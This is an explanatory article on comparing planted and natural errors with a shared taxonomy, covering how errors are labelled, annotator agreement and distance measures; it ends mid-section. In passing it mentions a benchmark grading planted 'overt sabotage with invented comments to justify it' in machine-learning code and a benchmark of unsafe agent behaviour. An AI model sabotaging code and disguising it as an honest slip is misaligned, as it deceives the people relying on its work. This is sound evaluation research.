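# Comparing the Types of Errors in Planted and Natural Flaws with a Shared Taxonomy

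## Planted errors, natural errors and why their types are compared

Researchers need examples of mistakes to train and test systems that find mistakes in text, code or reasoning. They often create these examples by deliberately adding errors to correct work. These are called planted, or synthetic, errors. A natural error is one that a person or a model made while trying to do the task correctly. Planted errors are useful only to the extent that they can stand in for natural ones. A common way to check this is to sort both into the same categories and compare how often each category occurs.

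In an invented example, the task is to write a line of Python that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list called `xs`.

```python
sorted(set(xs))[-2]   # correct
sorted(set(xs))[-1]   # planted error
sorted(xs)[-2]        # natural error
```

The correct line removes duplicates, sorts the rest and takes the second-to-last item. A program planted an error by applying the mechanical rule "shift a number by one", so the line now returns the largest value. The natural error comes from a model that attempted the task but did not remove duplicates. Its line correctly returns 7 for 4, 7, 9 but incorrectly returns 9 for 4, 7, 9, 9.

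The planted error shows up on any list with at least two distinct values. The natural error shows up only when the largest value is repeated, so a careless test would miss it. They also differ in type, since the planted error is a wrong constant and the natural error is an overlooked case. An error taxonomy is a written set of such types with rules for assigning each error to one of them. The error distribution of a set of errors is the share that falls into each type. If a training set consists mostly of wrong constants while models mostly overlook cases, comparing types will show that the two distributions differ.

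### Why researchers plant errors

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that natural hallucinations (model statements that conflict with the facts or with the material the model was given) are fairly rare, unpredictable, different from model to model and expensive to annotate. Instead of collecting these errors, the researchers had language models alter correct passages and correct records of AI agents at work. Each altered sample includes a record of the original wording, the new wording, the position and the type of change, so nobody has to find and label the error afterwards.

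Labels for natural errors are harder to get right, even when a machine assigns them. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) paired correct hardware designs with faulty ones, most of them written by language models, and counted a design as faulty if it failed a simulation. Inspection showed that six of the 120 designs labelled faulty were logically correct and failed only because of quirks of the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that AI reviewers had seemed to miss. Planted labels need some checking too. When Qiu and colleagues inspected samples by hand, about 98% of the alterations to text were valid, but only 84% of those to Chinese agent records were.

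Planting errors also lets designers control their types. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) describes a pipeline that picks a bug category at random, asks a language model to introduce a bug of that category by changing one line of a correct program, and keeps the result only if the program then fails its tests. Designers can make a rare category as common in the finished set as they like. According to the paper, when the model is not given a category, it tends to produce one family of bugs, typically faulty checks and conditions. In both cases, the construction procedure determines the distribution of errors, which is not guaranteed to resemble that of the errors models or people make.

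### What this means for a critic

A critic, such as OpenAI's CriticGPT, which reviews code, is a model trained to point out errors in another model's output. If a critic finds a share *r* of the errors of each type, and that type makes up a share *p* of the errors in a set, its overall detection rate is the sum of *p* × *r* over all types. For example, suppose a critic finds 90% of wrong constants and 30% of overlooked cases. In a planted set where four fifths of the errors are wrong constants and the rest are overlooked cases, it will find 78% of all errors. The same critic will find 42% in a natural set with those proportions reversed.

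Training can make this worse, since a critic that rarely sees a type of error has little chance to learn it. *RXSynth* (2026), a study of Java bugs, argues that a generated program with a genuine defect may still be a poor training example if the generated programs as a group differ too much from real ones. It cites work by Alrashedy and colleagues in which a selection of synthetic bugs close to real ones worked better than a larger unfiltered collection.

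Direct evidence about critics is limited. Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on their planted errors, and both improved on new errors from the same source. On outside test sets, the models improved for Chinese text but got worse for English text and agent records. The researchers suspect this is due to differences in error types and in the complexity of the context. However, only the agent set consists of natural errors. For the English set, the team had prompted a model to write wrong answers, so the drop there shows that training on one kind of planted error didn't carry over to another.

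*SAFE* (2026) trains a verifier to check the steps of multi-step reasoning. It compares training on planted errors alone with training that adds hard cases chosen after analyzing failures. Adding these cases raised performance by 2.9 percentage points on average, and by 6.1 points when the verifier worked with the small model Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that gain may come simply from having more data.

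Some evidence supports using planted errors for testing. Across 14 models, Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on their planted English text errors and accuracy on a comparison set that they treat as natural. For agent records the correlation was 0.17, although other measures of detection agreed better. So a planted set may rank detectors well in one domain and poorly in another, and a set that ranks them well is not necessarily good training material.

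### Natural, semi-natural and synthetic origins

Dividing errors into planted and natural is a little too simple, because researchers can also set up conditions that make a model likely to err. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination-detection benchmarks are built, distinguishes three origins of errors.

- **Natural** benchmarks collect what models produce in the intended task and label the errors afterwards. RAGTruth, which contains answers based on retrieved documents, is one of them. The errors are close to those in actual use, but their number and kind are hard to control.
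- **Semi-natural** benchmarks also contain genuine model errors, but their makers changed or selected the conditions to provoke them. PsiloQA withholds the context a model needs to answer a question. HaluEval-Wild picks real user queries that are likely to cause trouble.
- **Synthetic** benchmarks create the errors directly. HADES alters source text, and HaluEval generates hallucinated answers and filters them.

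Each semi-natural error is a natural error by the definition above, since the model was trying to answer correctly, but the way these errors are produced can skew their distribution. A benchmark that withholds context will be full of unsupported guesses, and Belikova and Rykov caution against treating such a set as an unbiased sample of the task. Something similar happens in code when a researcher hides a working function, asks a model to write it again and keeps the attempts that fail.

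A dataset's label is not always a reliable guide to how its errors arose. Qiu and colleagues include material from the FAVA dataset in their natural comparison set, while Belikova and Rykov list FAVA-Bench as synthetic. Anyone who takes a "natural" reference distribution from an existing dataset has to check how its errors were produced.

### Four meanings of "realistic"

Researchers who plant errors usually claim that the errors are realistic. "Realistic" can mean at least four things, and a set of errors can be realistic in one sense but not another.

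*Coverage* means that the types of natural error also occur in the planted set, however rarely. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* gives a sense of how incomplete simple rules can be. The default operations of two standard tools for making small changes to code reach only 10 of the 23 kinds of bug in its taxonomy. No operation produces, for instance, a default value that separate calls to a function share by accident. (The 23 kinds come from a written list and not from a sample of natural bugs, so this is coverage of the taxonomy.)

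*Frequency* means that each type makes up about the same share of planted errors as of natural ones. A planted set can have full coverage and still fail on frequency. *What Bugs Do Prolog Students Write?* (2026) describes a generator weighted to imitate the bugs of students learning the programming language Prolog. For most categories, the planted and natural shares differed by no more than two percentage points. But bugs involving the "cut", a command that stops the search for further solutions, made up 6.93% of student bugs and only 1.30% of planted ones, even though the planted set included both kinds of cut bug.

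*Difficulty* means that the planted errors are as hard to find as the natural ones. Mahmud's benchmark allows an unusually clean test because it includes three versions of each of 42 hardware designs: a correct one, one with a planted bug and one with a bug that a language model made. Twelve models reviewed each version separately, giving 504 judgements for each kind of bug. They missed the natural bug in 28 judgements and the planted bug in 9. Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to find because they change one visible symbol, whereas a model's own bug is in code generated to look right. The comparison keeps the design the same but not the type of bug, so part of the gap may come from a different mix of types.

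Planted errors are not always easier. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, trained models on real bug fixes run in reverse, so that they learned to turn working code into broken code. Four coding models repaired between 17% and 37% of the bugs from the stronger version of this method, against 70% to 97% of the real ones in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. (This is difficulty of repair, which is related to difficulty of finding but not the same.)

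*Appearance* means that a planted error, seen in its context, looks like an honest mistake. *BuggyMLE* (2026), which plants bugs in machine-learning code, rates each bug's appearance from 1 to 5. The lowest rating goes to overt sabotage with invented comments to justify it, and the highest goes to slips such as returning the sort order of items when the task called for their ranks. Chen and colleagues showed three software engineers pairs of bugs, one planted and one real, and asked which they would be more likely to meet in real development. The majority chose the planted bug in 61.2% of pairs. These planted bugs therefore looked at least as natural as real ones, and they were much harder to repair.

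A test of whether planted errors look natural depends on what they are compared with. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, experienced programmers tried to tell the benchmark's bugs from "naturally occurring" ones, which came from DebugBench, a benchmark the same paper describes as synthetic. They were right 55.0% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. The result suggests that the programmers could not reliably tell two sets of planted bugs apart, but it does not show how either set compares with natural bugs.

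A comparison by taxonomy measures frequency but partly misses coverage, because it can only show which categories are covered. If a taxonomy has a single class called "logic error", both faulty lines in the Python example belong to it, so the planted set will count as covering the natural error. Natural errors that fit no named category go into a residual class, "other", where very different errors can look like a match.

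Difficulty and appearance need separate tests, and some studies run both. *BugPilot* (2025), for example, reports bug types, the size of the code changes and a coding agent's success rate separately. The separation matters in practice because planted errors can closely match the frequencies of a model's own errors without teaching it to recognise those errors as reliably. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports such a match, but models trained on the planted errors recognised natural errors far less often than planted ones.

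### Synthetic tasks are a different matter

Comparisons of planted and natural errors are easy to confuse with another kind of study, which also compares error types between "synthetic" and "real" data. In *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025) asked seven language models to write Python classes (bundles of data and functions that belong together). One hundred tasks came from ClassEval, a hand-written benchmark. Another 400 came from real open-source projects, half from projects begun after the models' training data ended and half from older ones. The models passed 84–89% of the tests on the hand-written tasks and 25–34% on the real ones.

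The errors also had a different distribution. The most frequent types, as percentages of all errors in each set, were these:

| Python error | Hand-written tasks | Older real classes | Newer real classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError (a test's check fails) | 71.80 | 5.34 | 17.57 |
| AttributeError (an object lacks the requested part) | 2.14 | 49.41 | 45.67 |
| TypeError (a value is of the wrong kind) | 2.33 | 22.14 | 23.78 |
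| NameError (a name has no definition) | 14.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

The models made all of these errors while trying to write correct code, so every column describes natural errors. The word "synthetic" refers to the tasks, not the errors. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether planted bugs resemble natural ones.

The same seven models produced very different distributions of natural errors when the tasks and tests changed. Some of the difference comes from the tests, which Rahman and colleagues found were mostly simple equality checks for the hand-written tasks but included more checks on types and outside dependencies for the real classes. An exception type also shows how a program failed, which may not reveal the mistake that caused the failure. Still, the shift is large enough to matter when comparing planted and natural errors. If the planted errors come from textbook exercises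 and the natural errors from working software, a gap between their distributions may be due to the different tasks rather than the planting. A fair comparison takes both kinds of error from the same tasks, or at least from tasks of the same kind.

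## Building one taxonomy and labelling both sets with it

Once the planted and natural errors come from comparable tasks, annotators can sort both into the same categories. They decide what counts as one error, draft the categories, test them on a small sample and write rules for doubtful cases. Then they label both sets without knowing whether each error was planted or natural, and settle their disagreements. A careless choice at any of these steps can create a false difference between the two sets or hide a real one.

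### What counts as one error

The unit is the thing that receives a label. It can be a span (a marked stretch of text), a step in a chain of reasoning, a single claim or a whole answer.

Spans are the most precise unit, but annotators often disagree about where the errors are and how many there are. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared annotations of translation errors using F1, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely two annotators' marks agree. Human annotators reached only 0.51, even though a one-character overlap counted as a match. The number of spans also depends on who marks them. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models marked 1.4 errors per English-to-Czech example and humans marked 0.7, but for Icelandic the humans marked more (2.5 against 1.9). If a model labels one set and people label the other, the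 counts can differ even when the errors are the same.

*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) splits each wrong solution to a maths problem into numbered steps and labels only the first erroneous one. This gives exactly one label per solution but leaves out later errors. If a model misreads a problem and then makes an arithmetic slip, the first-error rule records only the misreading. The rule therefore undercounts arithmetic slips in the natural set, but not those planted in otherwise correct solutions.

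*AlphaDiana* (2026), a study of AI agents on reasoning tasks, uses the whole attempt as its unit and counts each type of error at most once in it, so making the same kind of mistake five times counts no more than making it once. This unit suits long records, but planted and natural records may hold different numbers of errors. *Aegis* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) planted an average of 2.6 errors in each record of several AI agents working together, while the people who checked a sample each named a single root cause per record.

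Errors in code are also harder to label because the labeller has to decide what the faulty program was trying to do. In *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied 557 wrong solutions by six language models. They debugged each solution following the model's own approach, because comparing it with the reference solution would have counted every legitimate difference in approach as an error. A planted bug doesn't pose this problem, because the edit that created it is on record.

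### Where the categories come from

Researchers can take categories from theory, the rules used to plant errors, natural errors, or a mix of planted and natural errors. The choice affects which set fits the taxonomy better.

In *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) found that earlier lists of mathematical errors had overlapping categories. They replaced them with four categories based on first-order logic, a formal language for facts and rules of inference: false premises, false rules, calculator errors and format errors. Because these categories come from logic and not from a set of planted or natural errors, they don't favour either. But they are broad. "False rule" includes misapplied operations, invalid inferences and missing steps, so a planted set full of misapplied operations could get the same label as a natural set full of missing steps.

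*FormalRx* (2026), which concerns faulty translations of mathematics into machine-checkable language, uses a 28-category taxonomy to guide the planting, so every planted error has a category by design. A natural error that the planting rules didn't anticipate has to go into "other" or the nearest named category. Using the nearest category hides the gap in the taxonomy, which "other" would have left visible.

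**A taxonomy built only from natural errors** is biased toward them. It fits natural errors well but has no category for a planted bug of a kind that no model produces. Wang and colleagues built their list this way, by reading wrong solutions and describing what they saw, a method called open coding.

Kong and colleagues combined the two approaches. They took 14 failure modes from MAST, a taxonomy built from more than 150 natural failures of multi-agent systems, and had a model plant errors of each mode, so the planted set covers the whole taxonomy by construction. Its frequencies mostly reflect the planting plan and which plantings made a run fail. Each mode accounts for between 6.1% and 9.3% of the 24,843 planted errors. The researchers present this even spread as protection against bias, which is reasonable for training data, but an even spread can't match a natural distribution in which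 some modes are common and others rare.

Drafters can **pool both sets** by mixing equal numbers of planted and natural errors, hiding their origin and writing categories for the mixture. Either set can then contribute a category. This is probably the best choice for a comparison, but if one set is larger or more varied, it will get more of the narrow categories. Drafters who know where each error came from may also draw boundaries exactly where the two sets differ, which makes the sets look more different than they are.

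A language model can also draft the categories, as in a ten-category scheme for software bugs, but we still need to know which errors the model was given.

### Examples of categories

Two more published taxonomies show what such categories can look like. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024) sorts 333 faulty programs into ten bug patterns. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) covers answers to questions about scholarly papers and has several categories for missing content.

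| Kind of error | Some of the categories | Taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning slips | Wrong calculation; unsuitable theorem or strategy; invalid inference; wrong equations for the problem; ignored constraint; misread question | Yari and Koto |
| Factual errors | Incorrect fact or domain rule; misread source material; reliance on defective outside evidence | *AlphaDiana* |
| Code bugs | Missing condition; incorrect condition; wrong constant; wrong method or variable; undefined name; infinite loop | Wang and colleagues |
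| Omissions in code | Missing corner case; incomplete generation | Tambon and colleagues |
| Omissions in answers | Incomplete definition; incomplete references; gap in a timeline | *An Expert Schema* |

The Python example from the previous section shows how much an error's label depends on the taxonomy. The natural line failed to remove duplicates. This fits well in Wang and colleagues' category "missing one step", which they illustrate with a function that counts distinct characters without first converting them to lower case. The error would more likely count as a missing corner case under the scheme of Tambon and colleagues, and as a false rule under the logical scheme of Samineni and colleagues. All three labels are defensible, so both sets need to be labelled with the same taxonomy.

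### Piloting the categories and writing the rules

A pilot shows whether different people can apply the categories in the same way. Two members of Wang's team read 160 faulty solutions and drafted seven categories for the cause of an error. Four members then labelled ten more solutions independently. Their agreement was only 0.37 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. They traced the disagreements to missing categories, expanded the list to 11 and reached 0.68 on the next ten solutions. With 13 categories they reached 0.84 on another ten, and two of them reached 0.91 on the remaining solutions. Batches of ten are small, so the scores are noisy, but the improvement is large. The whole labelling process took about 328 person-hours.

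More rounds of labelling can complete a taxonomy's list of categories without clarifying the boundaries between them. Tambon and colleagues found eight categories in a pilot of 33 programs and added one in each of the next two rounds. Four further rounds of 50 programs produced no new ones, but the share of programs that both coders labelled identically moved between 68% and 86% with no clear trend.

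Tambon's team also relabelled earlier programs whenever a category changed. This matters when comparing planted and natural errors, because annotators who finish the planted set and then refine the categories on the natural set will have labelled the two sets with different taxonomies. Putting both kinds of error in every batch avoids this.

Tie-breaking rules settle ambiguous cases. *AlphaDiana* states what evidence each of its 17 categories requires and what doesn't qualify. To label a reasoning error, the annotator has to identify the faulty step, because a wrong final answer is not enough. To label repetition, the annotator has to compare at least two cycles and exclude justified retries. Samineni and colleagues allow "calculator error" only if the arithmetic is wrong, so correct arithmetic on the wrong numbers goes in another category.

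*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) describes an automated version of the pilot. Four language models label sample records, and the system merges, adds or renames categories until average agreement reaches a kappa of 0.75 and a separate coverage score reaches 0.70. Each round uses only five records, and the models discuss their labels and share notes, so their labels aren't fully independent. Using agreement as the target is also a more general problem, because merging two categories that annotators confuse will raise agreement but may remove the distinction that separates planted errors from natural ones.

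### Errors that fit several categories or none

Some errors fit two categories even with good rules. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, tells its annotator to refine the definitions or create a new category when this happens. Disagreements remained at some boundaries between categories. For example, misapplied domain knowledge could be a conceptual error or a reasoning error.

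One option is to give each error a primary and a secondary label and compare only the primary ones. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) does this to compare the distributions of two sets of ideas. The shares then add up to 100%, but annotators need a rule for deciding which label is primary. "Choose the earliest cause" and "choose the most serious consequence" can produce different distributions from the same errors.

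The alternative is to answer yes or no for every category. *AlphaDiana* does this, and found reasoning errors in 83.2% of its incorrect attempts, repetitive cycles in 67.1% and faulty checks in 57.5%. These three figures alone add up to more than 200%, so they don't form an error distribution in the sense used here. Researchers can compare them category by category, but can't put them directly into a formula that requires shares that sum to 100%.

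If the "other" category holds 2% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones, the taxonomy was probably made for the planted set. Almaghout and colleagues found that human annotators almost never agreed on which translation errors belonged in "other" (an F1 of 0.02), and all four models they tested scored zero. Equal shares of "other" are therefore weak evidence that the two sets match. Somebody should read the "other" errors from both sets and create a new category when a type keeps recurring. *Reading, Not Thinking* advises against categories that apply to only one or two errors, which is a sensible lower limit.

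### Omissions

An omission leaves no faulty text to mark. If a medical note leaves out a patient's allergy, every sentence in the note may still be true. Annotators can find the error only by comparing the note with something else, such as a transcript of the consultation. Almaghout's annotators followed a translation scheme that lets them mark the original text as well as the translation, so they can attach an omission to the words the translator left out. Where there is no source text, annotators need a list of what a complete answer should contain.

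They also need to decide which omissions are errors, since any summary leaves out most of its source. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied notes written by AI systems that listen to medical consultations. They wanted to grade omissions by importance, but two models grading the same details barely agreed (a kappa of 0.177). With a written rubric, agreement rose to 0.662, but this figure comes from a different pair of models grading different details, so the rubric may not account for the whole improvement.

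Planting an omission means deleting text, which is hard because documents often repeat facts. In Fox's notes, 32% of the facts appeared in more than one place. The team made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, and a panel of models accepted only 71. Most of the others failed because some form of the fact remained or because the note no longer read naturally. When the team deliberately left a trace of the fact, the panel accepted 114 of 151 attempts. A planted set is therefore likely to contain too many omissions of isolated facts that are easy to cut out, since natural omissions aren't restricted in this way.

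Models have particular trouble detecting omissions. Fox and colleagues gave eight designs of model judge a correct note and a flawed version of it, and measured how often the judge scored the flawed version lower. The judges did so 79–94% of the time when content was added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when it was omitted, where chance is 50%. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports a similar result for answer keys. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, caught 71% of the wrong entries researchers had added but only 10% of the correct entries they had deleted.

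Difficulty detecting omissions seems to be mainly a weakness of models. In the translation data, human annotators agreed about as well on omissions (an F1 of 0.36) as on mistranslations (0.37). The four models scored between 0.06 and 0.30 against humans on omissions, though three of them came within 0.03 of the human score on mistranslations. Fox and colleagues also cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other planted errors.

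The planter has a record of every deletion in the planted set, but a model labelling the natural set will miss many of the omissions there. The planted set will then appear to contain too many omissions. Fox's team improved detection by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then check each one against the note, but the better of their two methods still flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions. For now, human annotators with a checklist are the safer choice for labelling omissions.

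### Labelling blind and settling disagreements

Annotators should not know which category the planter intended or whether an error is planted or natural. Kong and colleagues hid the intended category from three experts who labelled 100 records, but all the records were planted, so there was no origin to hide. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), two people looked for corrections in a model's responses without seeing whether each response came from the experimental or the control group.

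Many clues can reveal whether an error is planted or natural. A planted bug may come with a revealing comment or a different file format. Kong's team removed timestamps, file paths and similar traces before comparing planted and natural records by computer, because these traces would have made the two sets trivially easy to tell apart. The same cleaning would help keep human annotators blind to each error's origin. Planted errors also have a correct original, which makes the mistake obvious, while natural errors usually don't. Annotators should see either no originals or a corrected version of every error, including the natural ones. Asking them afterwards to guess each error's origin would show whether the blinding worked.

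The planted errors need labelling too, even though the planter had a category in mind for each, because the comparison depends on what each error turned out to be. A model asked to plant a faulty condition may produce something that any reader would call a missing step. Having people check the intended categories may not be enough, since it is easier to accept a label than to choose one. For *FormalRx*, human checkers looked at 200 planted errors together with their assigned categories and found 98% of the labels correct. In *ArabiGEE* (2026), a study of Arabic grammar errors, two annotators labelled 1,000 word pairs independently and disagreed on 28% of them, even though they had designed the taxonomy themselves. The tasks differ, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

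After labelling, the annotators discuss their disagreements or ask a third person to decide. The *ArabiGEE* annotators attributed about 60% of their disagreements to oversights, such as a missed label, and the rest to differences of interpretation. Annotators only need to correct oversights, but a difference of interpretation requires a new rule, which they then have to apply to both sets.

Zhu, Qi and Lau (2023), in *Annotating and Detecting Fine-grained Factual Errors for Dialogue Summarization*, settled nearly all disagreements in meetings and discarded the 0.3% of sentences on which annotators could not agree, a negligible loss. But if annotators discard many more natural errors than planted ones, the remaining natural errors will be the clear-cut ones, and the two sets will look more alike than they are.

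### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label at random will still agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The observed agreement is the share of errors to which both annotators gave the same label. The expected agreement is the product of the two annotators' shares for each category, summed over all categories. If both put 40% of the errors in one category and 30%, 20% and 10% in three others, the expected agreement is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30.

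Suppose the two annotators agree on 80% of the errors and their expected agreement is 30%. Then kappa is (0.80 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.71. If there are only two categories and both annotators put about 82% of the errors in the same one, the expected agreement rises to about 70%. The same 80% observed agreement then gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.33.

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts agreed on 92.6% of the labels, but their kappa was 0.067 because nearly all the labels were "correct". The paper therefore also reports a version of kappa adjusted for this imbalance. A low kappa can mean that annotators were careless, or that one category was so common that there was little room to beat chance. Telling which requires the observed agreement and each category's share of the labels.

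Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who each give one label per error. If several labels are allowed, annotators can treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, as in *SpatialViz-Bench* (2025). Kappa there averaged 0.88 and ranged from 0.75 for method errors to 1.00 for calculation and reasoning errors. Reporting kappa by category shows which parts of a comparison are reliable.

Large projects often have many annotators who each label only some of the errors. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, is designed to work with these missing labels. It can also count some disagreements as worse than others. Any two different labels normally count as a full disagreement when error categories are unordered, but for scores the penalty can grow with the distance between them, which is how Almaghout and colleagues used it. They cite 0.667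 as the lowest value that supports even tentative conclusions, and agreement on their overall translation scores was well below that.

Annotators can agree that an error exists but disagree on its type. Zhu and colleagues had six pairs of annotators check sentences in summaries of dialogues, using six categories of factual error. Kappa ranged from 0.39 to 0.59 on whether a sentence contained an error. When annotators also had to match on the type, kappa fell for every pair, ranging from 0.25 to 0.44. *ATBench* (2026), which covers unsafe behaviour by AI agents, shows that some parts of an error's type can be harder to label than others. Three annotators matched the benchmark's final labels about 85% of the time on the source of the risk and on the harm it caused, but only 60–72% of the time on how the agent had failed.

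The planter can usually show that a planted error exists, for example because a program now fails its tests, but whether a natural error exists is often a judgement. In *On the Limits of Scale* (2026), three people examined 127 apparent errors by models that process images and text. They agreed moderately well on which errors were genuine (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.65), and by majority they attributed 15.7% of the cases to faulty or ambiguous reference answers. Without this check, a natural set includes things that aren't errors, and annotators will still assign them to categories. It therefore makes sense to report agreement on existence first, and then agreement on type for only the errors both annotators found.

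### Language models as annotators

Models now do much of this labelling, and in some studies they agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *AlphaDiana*, GPT-5.6-sol labelled 2,857 incorrect attempts, and two people labelled a separate sample to check it. On 42 usable attempts with 17 yes-or-no decisions each, the model agreed with the people on 88.0% of decisions (a kappa of 0.538), and the people agreed with each other on 86.8% (0.472). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't show that the model is better. The model found 55% of the errors that one annotator had marked and 75% of those that the other had marked, so its measured agreement with people depends heavily on which person it is compared with.

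Other results vary with the task:

- In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, kappa between a model and two of the researchers was 0.81–0.93. The researchers were auditing the model's output, which probably raised agreement.
- In *Reading, Not Thinking*, kappa between human and model annotators was at least 0.57 on a sample of 50 errors.
- Samineni and colleagues found that GPT-4o assigned the right label to only 57.8% of reasoning samples. Their test set had 25 samples for each error type and 100 without errors. With four types, always answering "no error" would have scored 50%.
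- In *ATBench*, the best model identified how an agent had failed in just 16.5% of cases.

Average scores can hide weaknesses that matter for error distributions. In the study by Almaghout and colleagues, models came close to human agreement on mistranslations, which are common, but scored at or near zero on many rare categories. Humans also did poorly on most of these, though usually less so. (The team had turned off reasoning for two of the four models and set it to low for a third, so better results may be possible.) A model that overlooks rare types will make any distribution look more concentrated than it is. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* reports that a person and a model agreed more than two people did on a yes-or-no question, but less on a five-level scale, because the model tended to merge the finer levels.

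Using the same model to plant and label errors can bias the comparison with natural errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark of errors planted in scientific papers, the model that inserted the errors also sorted them into six categories. Such a model may interpret the categories in its own way and plant errors that fit that interpretation, which would make its labels more consistent for planted errors than for natural ones. A different model, or preferably a person, should check a sample of the labels from each set.

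*FLAWS* also shows why labelling should come after filtering. The researchers filtered the planted errors in several steps, one of which removed nearly all the implementation errors. Labels assigned before filtering would not have reflected the mix of errors in the final set.

### Why each set needs its own agreement figure

Studies often check their labels on one set, or on both combined, and report a single figure. Comparing planted and natural errors requires a separate figure for each set, because labelling mistakes in either can change the measured gap between them.

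The limited evidence doesn't show a clear difference in how consistently people label planted and natural errors. Kong's three experts reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85 on planted errors, and the human annotators in the original MAST study had a reported kappa of 0.88 on natural errors with the same 14 categories. The annotators and the records were different, so this isn't a controlled test. Planted errors may still be easier to label, because most come from a single change designed to fit a category, whereas a natural error may combine several problems.

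Kappa also depends on how common each category is. Suppose annotators agree on 80% of the errors in both sets. If the planted errors are spread evenly over 14 categories, the expected agreement is about 7% and kappa is 0.78. If 60% of the natural errors fall into one category and the rest are spread evenly over the others, the expected agreement is about 37% and kappa is 0.68. Kappa differs even though the annotators agreed equally often on both sets, so each kappa should be reported with the observed agreement.

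Calculating a single kappa for the combined sets can be even more misleading. Suppose there are two categories, and annotators believe that 90% of planted errors belong to the first and 90% of natural errors to the second. They can tell which set each error came from, and they assign labels at random in those proportions without reading the errors. Within each set they will agree 82% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so both kappas are zero. Pooling equal numbers from the two sets leaves the observed agreement at 82% but lowers the expected agreement to 50%, which raises kappa to 0.64. That would look like respectable agreement, but the labels would show a large gap between planted and natural errors that came entirely from the annotators' expectations.

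## Calculating the gap between two sets of labels

Once both sets have labels, researchers can count how often each category occurs and calculate how far apart the two distributions are. They use several formulas for this, and the same data can look close under one and far apart under another. Here is an invented example with 100 planted and 100 natural errors, so the counts are also percentages:

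| Category | Planted | Natural | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning slip | 50 | 30 | +20 |
| Factual error | 35 | 25 | +10 |
| Omission | 5 | 35 | −30 |
| Other | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Percentages don't show how many errors a set contains. *Error-Supervised Synthetic Learner Writing for Automated Essay Scoring* (2026), which compares real and synthetic essays by language learners, therefore also reports the number of errors per 100 words. It calculates the gap separately for each proficiency level or essay score. Otherwise, a planted set could match overall but have the wrong errors at every level, for example if beginners' and advanced learners' mistakes were swapped.

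### Total variation distance

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares:

total variation = ½ × sum of |planted share − natural share|

In the example, the differences are 0.20, 0.10, 0.30 and 0. They add up to 0.60, and half of that gives a total variation distance of 0.30, so 30 of the 100 planted errors would have to change category for the two sets to match. The formula halves the sum because each change removes an error from one category and adds it to another, so the sum counts it twice.

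The distance also limits how much the mix of types can change a critic's overall detection rate. Suppose a critic finds 90% of the errors in the type it detects best and 30% in the type it detects worst. Moving 30% of the errors between types can change the overall rate by at most 0.30 × 60 = 18 percentage points. This limit assumes that planted and natural errors of the same type are equally easy to find, which often isn't true.

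A rise from 1% to 6% adds as much to total variation as a rise from 35% to 40%. Some measures give more weight to rare categories. *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025), which plants errors in data tables, uses a weighted Jaccard similarity to compare which columns the errors fall in. It divides the smaller share by the larger one for each column, then averages the results. For the four categories above, the ratios are 0.60, 0.71, 0.14 and 1, and their average is 0.61. A perfect match would score 1.

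### Kullback-Leibler and Jensen-Shannon divergence

Kullback-Leibler divergence compares ratios of shares instead of differences. For two distributions P and Q with shares *p* and *q*:

KL(P‖Q) = sum of *p* × log₂(*p*/*q*)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence depends on which distribution comes first. In the example, it is 0.40 bits with the planted set first and 0.64 bits with the natural set first. Omissions are seven times as common in the natural set, and that large ratio gets a weight of 35% when the natural set comes first but only 5% when the planted set does.

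An empty category causes a bigger problem because it can make the whole sum infinite. If the planted set had no omissions, the second calculation would include 0.35 × log₂(0.35/0), which is infinite. Even a single natural omission would have this effect. Planted sets can easily have empty categories, because a planting rule may never produce some types of error.

One remedy is to add a small number to every count before calculating the shares. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) does the equivalent by estimating the shares with a Dirichlet prior (a starting assumption about how common each category is). But Kullback-Leibler divergence can depend heavily on the number added. If the five planted omissions had been labelled "other" instead, adding 1 to every count would give a divergence of 1.40 bits with the natural set first, while adding 0.1 would give 2.56 bits.

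Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem by comparing each distribution with their average, M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ × KL(P‖M) + ½ × KL(Q‖M)

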